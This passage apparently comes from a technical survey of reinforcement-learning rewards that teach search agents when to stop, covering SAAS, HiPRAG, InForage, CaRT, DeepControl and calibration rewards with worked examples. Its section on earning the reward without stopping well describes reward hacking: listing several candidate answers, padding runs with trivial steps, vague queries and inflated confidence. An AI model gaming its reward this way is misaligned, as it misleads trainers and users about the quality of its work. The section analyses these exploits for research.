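The stopping rules and checks in the previous section work only in a harness that includes them, but training can change how the model itself decides when to stop. In reinforcement learning, whether the agent learns to stop at the right time depends on what the reward measures.

### What an outcome reward leaves out

Developers usually train search agents with an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. The simplest version gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. If a wrong answer instead gets -1, answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

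The scoring also determines how much an agent gains by checking an answer. Suppose its answer has a 60% chance of being right, and one more search would reveal whether it is right without suggesting an alternative. With no penalty for wrong answers, the agent scores 0.6 on average whether or not it checks. With the penalty, it averages 0.2 if it answers immediately and 0.6 if it checks first, because it can abstain if the answer turns out to be wrong.

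An outcome reward also gives a lucky stop the same credit as a justified one. Sun, Wu and Mao (2026), in *Search When Needed, Proceed When Reliable*, point out that an agent that answers correctly without searching may have known the answer or guessed it. An agent may also search usefully and still answer wrongly because it reasons badly afterwards.

An outcome reward can lead an agent to search too much. In *SAAS*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent from scratch with such a reward. By training step 50, it almost never answered without searching, and eventually about 50% of its searches were redundant, made after it already had enough evidence. Searching often led to a right answer and never reduced the reward, so the agent learned to do it by default. This fits the SeekBench comparison, in which trained agents answered prematurely less often than an untrained model but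 sometimes failed to answer even when they had good evidence.

### Charging for each search

Training can discourage unnecessary searches by subtracting a penalty for each one, but too large a penalty teaches the agent to stop early. In the contract example, suppose the reward is the F1 score of the list. A list based on the first 100 records scores 0.57. With 200 records, the agent would find about 24 of the 30 contracts and score 0.89, and with all 250 it would score 1. The second call adds 0.32 and the third adds 0.11. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, reading all the records gives the highest reward. With a penalty of 0.15, stopping after 200 records does, so training would teach the agent to stop there and miss about six contracts.

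A penalty for each search can do more harm early in training, before the agent has learned to use search results. Suppose an agent can answer a type of question from memory 30% of the time. After two searches, a skilled searcher would be right 90% of the time, but a beginner only 45%. If a correct answer adds 1 to the reward and each search subtracts 0.1, the skilled agent averages 0.7 by searching. The beginner averages 0.25 by searching and 0.3 by guessing, so training discourages the beginner from practising search.

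Tang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they added a fixed penalty for searching. Accuracy was lower than with the outcome reward alone, the model searched much less, and training collapsed around step 250. The right amount of searching also changed during training. The model could answer 12.7% of questions without searching at step 100 and 24.3% at step 300.

The SAAS method tries to penalize only unnecessary searches. During training, the agent attempts each question several times with search and several times without it.

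- If at least two attempts without search succeed, every search costs α.
- If no attempt succeeds without search but some succeed with it, the agent pays α only for searches beyond N_min, the smallest number in any successful attempt.
- Otherwise, searches are free.

For a question that needs searching, a fully correct answer after N searches therefore receives a reward of 1 − α max(0, N − N_min). Answers that are not fully correct receive no penalty for extra searches. The penalty applies only in a second stage, after the agent has trained on the outcome reward until its scores stop improving.

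Tang and colleagues tested SAAS on seven sets of factual questions. With the small model Qwen2.5-3B, the agent got 45.8% right and made 1.13 searches per question. The best competing method, from *HiPRAG* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), got 43.6% right with 1.89 searches. Penalising searches from the start of training lowered SAAS's accuracy to 40.9%, which supports the idea that agents must learn to search before they learn to limit their searches.

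With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, SAAS made fewer than half as many searches as HiPRAG (0.97 versus 2.19) and was slightly less accurate (48.7% versus 49.8%). On Natural Questions, one of the seven sets, it got 47.8% right, compared with HiPRAG's 56.0%, so some of the searches it skipped would probably have helped.

One weakness of SAAS is that a single lucky guess can lower N_min. Suppose a question needs three searches, but an agent that stops after one has a 10% chance of guessing right. If five attempts stop after one search, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them succeeds. If one does, N_min is 1, and every attempt that makes all three searches is penalized for two that it needed.

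### Judging each step

HiPRAG divides a run into steps. At each step, the agent either searches or relies on what it already knows. HiPRAG checks these steps during training and gives a bonus for well-judged ones.

- For a search step, the model has to answer the same query without searching. If GPT-4.1 mini judges that this answer means the same as the step's conclusion, the step counts as over-search.
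- For a step without a search, GPT-5 mini checks the facts and the logic. If it finds an error, the step counts as under-search.

With the weights that Wu and colleagues used in their main experiments, the reward is

R = 0.8A + 0.2F + 0.4 × A × F × (good steps / all steps),

where A is 1 if the answer is right and F is 1 if the run follows the required format. A right answer in a correctly formatted run with four good steps out of five earns 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.32 = 1.32. A wrong answer in the right format earns 0.2 however good or bad the steps were. The bonus therefore separates better from worse successful runs, but gives no information about where a failed run went wrong.

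Wu and colleagues trained agents on two sets of factual questions and tested them on seven. PPO and GRPO in the table are reinforcement learning algorithms. The over-search rate is a share of the search steps, and the under-search rate is a share of the other steps.

| Model and algorithm | Reward | Correct answers | Over-search | Under-search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | no step bonus | 61.2% | 5.2% | 43.3% |
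| | HiPRAG | 67.2% | 2.3% | 32.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | no step bonus | 53.3% | 7.6% | 33.9% |
| | HiPRAG | 64.5% | 6.2% | 29.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | no step bonus | 59.3% | 6.1% | 47.5% |
| | HiPRAG | 64.1% | 4.9% | 38.1% |
| | over-search check only | 58.8% | 4.9% | 52.7% |
| | under-search check only | 63.3% | 6.6% | 16.9% |

The paper's abstract reports a fall in over-search from over 27% to 2.3%, but the 27% figure is for agents from earlier work. The same model, trained the same way without the bonus, over-searched in 5.2% of its search steps, so the bonus roughly halved the rate. The paper also highlights an under-search rate of 29.0%, from a different run. In that run, under-search fell on HotpotQA and one small test set but rose on the other five, including from 14% to 45% on TriviaQA. Checking only for under-search gave the lowest average under-search rate, 16.9%. Checking only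 for over-search made under-search more common, as a penalty on searching might.

HiPRAG's under-search rate doesn't measure premature stopping directly. If the contract agent correctly notes that 12 of its 100 records contain the clause and then answers, that step contains no error. Wu and colleagues deliberately don't penalise correct but incomplete steps, because doing so would push agents to search too much.

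Over-search rates also depend on the definition. Tang and colleagues count searches made after the agent has enough evidence, and by that measure HiPRAG's rate was 19.5%. They also found that HiPRAG's agent searched on every question it could have answered from memory.

Sun and colleagues replace HiPRAG's yes-or-no verdicts with a sliding scale, in a method they call metacognitive reliability supervision. It starts from how predictable the model finds its own words. For a conclusion of T tokens, the uncertainty is

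U = −(1/T) × (sum of the logarithms of the tokens' probabilities).

Before training, they had the model write 32 conclusions in each of 50,000 situations and checked how many were right. This gave them a curve for converting average uncertainty into an estimated reliability between 0 and 1. During training, the method removes the conclusion of each step, has the model write new ones, and uses the curve to estimate their reliability. The step then gets one of two scores:

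- search: reliability with the retrieved passages − reliability without them
- no search: reliability − b, where b is a fixed reference from before training.

Suppose b is 0.6. If the model's reliability is 0.3, continuing without a search scores −0.3, while a search that raises reliability to 0.8 scores 0.5. If reliability is 0.9, continuing scores 0.3, while a search that raises it to 0.92 scores 0.02. The agent therefore scores higher by searching in the first case and by continuing in the second.

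The total reward is 0.8 for a right answer, 0.2 for the right format, and 0.2 times the average step score. Unlike HiPRAG's bonus, the step scores count even when the final answer is wrong, so an agent can learn from a good search in a failed run.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the method answered 69.3% of questions correctly using 1.64 searches per question, compared with 67.2% and 1.76 for HiPRAG. It made 21% fewer searches than HiPRAG on questions that need one fact and 7% more on questions that need several, which suggests that it adjusted its searching to how much evidence each question needed.

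With a 3B model, step scores raised accuracy from 61.2% to 65.9%. Most of that gain depended on using the curve to estimate reliability. When Sun and colleagues used the model's raw confidence instead, accuracy was only 61.9%. Each training step took 14.6% longer than with HiPRAG, mainly because the model had to write the extra conclusions.

### Rewarding evidence found along the way

If the trainers know which documents a question requires, they can reward the agent for finding them. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Scent of Knowledge*, do this with InForage, the training method based on foraging theory. Its reward is

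R = 0.95^max(0, T − 2) × (outcome + 0.2 × gain),

where T is the number of steps, including the final answer, and gain is the share of the required documents that the agent has found. Each step beyond the second reduces the reward by 5%.

Suppose a question requires four documents, the agent finds one per search, and its answer is right 80% of the time once it has all four. Finishing the search takes five steps and earns an average reward of 0.95³ × (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.857. Stopping after two documents takes three steps and earns 0.95 × (q + 0.1), where q is the chance of being right at that point. Stopping early therefore earns more only if q is above 80%, because the reward for evidence almost exactly offsets the penalty for the two extra searches. Without the reward for evidence, q would only need to be above 72%.

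Few question sets record which documents an answer requires, so Qian and Liu built one from web pages published in early 2025. Annotators produced 500 questions by following chains of searches, with each question combining at least four facts, and GPT-4o then produced 20,000 more in the same way. Qian and Liu applied the full reward only to these questions, because the two older sets they also trained on lack this record.

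With Qwen2.5-3B, InForage averaged 41.0% correct on eight test sets, compared with 35.6% for Search-R1, the best alternative. On the 500 test questions from the new set, it got 44.1% right, compared with 36.7% for the best alternative. Part of the gain came from the new training questions, since scores fell without them. Removing the evidence reward also lowered scores across the test sets. Removing the penalty for extra steps lowered scores on every set except the new one, whose questions require the longest searches. A penalty that suits simple questions may therefore be too large for complex ones.

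In the contract example, a trainer who knew that all 250 records mattered could set the gain to the share of them the agent had read. The agent would receive some reward for each new page, even if its list was still incomplete. An all-or-nothing outcome reward would give it nothing until it had read enough to find all 30 contracts.

### Showing the agent where to stop

Another approach is to train the agent on examples of good and bad stops. Runs with enough evidence also tend to be longer, so a model may learn to stop at a certain length. *CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by training on pairs of nearly identical histories, including one set built from simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient.

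1. GPT-4o plays the doctor, and either GPT-4o or the older GPT-4 plays the patient. After each question and answer, another model attempts the diagnosis 50 times, and its success rate measures how much the conversation has revealed.
2. The researchers find a point where a single exchange raises the success rate by at least 50 percentage points. They label this history "stop".
3. GPT-4o replaces the last question with a different one, repeatedly if necessary, until the success rate is below 30%. They label this version "continue".
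4. GPT-4o writes an explanation for each label, and the researchers train the model on the histories, explanations and labels.

Both histories in a pair have the same number of exchanges, so length can't explain the labels. Zhang and colleagues likewise compared agents at the same step with different evidence in their time-matched contrast.

The pairs supplied 1,950 of the 4,780 training examples. Liu and colleagues added the rest, which were earlier parts of conversations labelled "continue". The trained Qwen2.5-3B chose better stopping points than the untrained model or one trained on the same number of ordinary examples. It also did better than a rule that always stopped after a fixed number of questions, set to give the same average length. In three conversations that the researchers examined closely, the model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as the conversation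 grew longer, whatever the patient had said. The model trained on pairs became sharply more likely to stop when the decisive fact appeared.

The explanations may matter less than the pairs. In a test on 102 original and altered conversations, the untrained model made the right decision in 57%, the full version of CaRT in 66%, and a version trained on pairs without explanations in 85%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the version without explanations overfitted to this type of conversation. On skin conditions, which the training conversations did not cover, CaRT still did better than stopping after a fixed number of questions, but by a smaller margin.

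They also used the method to teach a model when to stop thinking about mathematics problems, with similar results, but did not test it on document searches. It works best when one fact suddenly makes the evidence sufficient, which happened in only 51 of their 261 test conversations. When an agent is building a list of contracts, no single exchange makes the list clearly complete.

*Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* describes DeepControl, which corrects the agent during training runs. After each search, a controller calculates

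utility = ρ × novelty + (1 − ρ) × effectiveness,

where ρ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between new information and information that helps with the task. If utility stays below a threshold for several searches in a row, the controller inserts the message "Stop searching". If the agent tries to answer while recent searches have been useful and its confidence in the correct answer is still low, the controller tells it to make one more search. This second message requires the correct answer, which only the trainers have. The controller intervenes less often as training goes on, and the finished agent works without it.

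The paper tests the stopping points by changing the number of searches after the agent decides to answer. The table shows the share of correct answers with Qwen2.5-3B.

| Question set | Agent's own stopping point | One extra search | Last search removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 53.3% | 51.8% | 40.1% |
| HotpotQA | 40.2% | 38.1% | 29.4% |

On average, the agent's last search was well worth making, and one more would have done slight harm. The agent may still have stopped too early on some questions, since the averages could miss this if extra searches hurt its answers to others. Compared with an agent trained without the controller, it searched less on Natural Questions (1.6 searches instead of 2.0), where most questions need one fact, and more on HotpotQA (2.4 instead of 1.8), where most need several. Training without the stop and continue messages lowered average accuracy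 on seven question sets from 41.1% to 38.0%.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A reward can also depend on the confidence that the agent states. Let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the stated confidence. One such reward is

R = y − (p − y)².

If an agent states confidence p in an answer that has probability q of being right, its average reward is q − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p². The derivative with respect to p is 2(q − p), so the average reward is highest, at q², when the agent states its true chance of being right (p = q). An agent with a 60% chance of being right averages 0.36 if it says 60% and 0.24 if it says 95%.

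This reward also gives the agent a reason to check its answer. In the earlier example, a search would reveal whether an answer with a 60% chance of being right is correct. After the search, the agent can state 100% or 0% confidence, which raises its average reward by 0.24, from 0.36 to 0.6. With the simple outcome reward, the search did not raise the average at all.

Sun and colleagues describe two methods related to the calibration reward that Xuan and colleagues used. One rewards confident search decisions that lead to correct answers. The other, BAPO, rewards the agent for admitting uncertainty, but only if none of its sampled attempts at the question succeeded, so the agent can't earn this reward by giving up on questions it sometimes answers correctly.

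When the answer is a list, the effect depends on how the trainers define a correct answer. If y is 1 whenever every listed contract contains the clause, the agent can truthfully report 99% confidence after reading 100 records. To make its confidence reflect completeness, the trainers would have to set y to 1 only when the list is also complete.

### Ways to earn the reward without stopping well

Agents can earn a reward in ways the reward's designers did not intend. The examples below are inferred from the reward formulas and scoring rules, not from observed cheating.

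HiPRAG and metacognitive reliability supervision both count an answer as right if it contains the correct text, so an agent could stop early and list several candidates. Wu and colleagues describe an agent, trained without their step bonus, that had to find the birthplace of the singer of "Slow Down". The question named the singer as Lacy J. Dalton, but the agent listed the birthplaces of three other performers. All three were wrong, but a single correct one would have earned full credit. The researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with the automatic scoring on 98 of them, so the problem was not common.

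HiPRAG's bonus depends on the share of steps that are good, so an agent could raise it by adding trivial steps. A right answer with two good steps out of four earns a reward of 1.2. Adding four steps that state obvious truths would make six of eight steps good and raise the reward to 1.3.

An agent could also make a search look necessary by wording the query vaguely. The over-search check gives the model only the query, so the model can't answer "Where was he born?" even if it could with the context. But a vague query tends to retrieve worse passages, and the agent earns the bonus only if its answer is right.

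Metacognitive reliability supervision relies on the model for evidence of its own reliability. The conversion curve stays fixed during training, so a model that became more confident without becoming more accurate would score higher for not searching. Sun and colleagues found that higher estimated reliability still went with higher accuracy after training, which suggests that the estimates still ranked conclusions usefully. However, the estimates could all have become too high. A false document might also receive a positive score if it made the model more confident in a wrong conclusion.

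InForage is harder to exploit because it compares the retrieved documents with a known list, although an agent could retrieve a document and ignore it.

Even when an agent isn't exploiting the reward, the judge may make mistakes. In a manual check of 200 runs, HiPRAG's judges were right about over-search 98.3% of the time and about under-search 95.6%. With a weaker judge that was right about under-search 92.5% of the time, the trained agent's under-search rate rose from 38.1% to 42.4%. Wu and colleagues suggest weaker judges miss some errors, which lets the agent stop too soon.

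The under-search judge also receives only the step itself and relies on its general knowledge. That may be enough for a question about a singer's birthplace, but general knowledge doesn't include the contents of a company's private contracts.

### Training with complete outputs

The agents in these experiments had at most 7 billion parameters, which is small compared with the leading models. Apart from CaRT, the methods were tested mostly on questions with short factual answers, using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and search tools that typically returned three passages at a time. Training a model to recognize when it has enough evidence to name a birthplace may not teach it to recognize when a list of contracts is complete.

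No experiment described here trained or tested an agent on output that a tool had cut without notice. DeepControl comes closest, because its agent first receives only the title and opening sentence of each passage and can then expand it. Removing this feature lowered average accuracy from 41.1% to 36.4%. But the agent has an action for reading the rest, so it doesn't have to discover that text is missing.

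An agent trained only on complete outputs could be well calibrated in training but overconfident in use. Suppose its answers are right 95% of the time when an output is complete and 35% of the time when a tool has cut it short. If one output in five is cut short and the agent can't tell which, its answers will be right 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 35% = 83% of the time, but it will still state 95% confidence. Training it on the same mixture of outputs it will see in use, with a reward for calibrated confidence, should teach it to state 83%.

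Training could also teach an agent to recognize that results have been cut off, if the output contains a sign of the cut. CaRT's method suggests using a pair of histories in which the agent has received the same 100 contracts, but the output gives a total of 100 in one and 250 in the other. The first would be labeled "stop" and the second "continue". Without the total, the histories would be identical, and training couldn't teach the agent to tell them apart.
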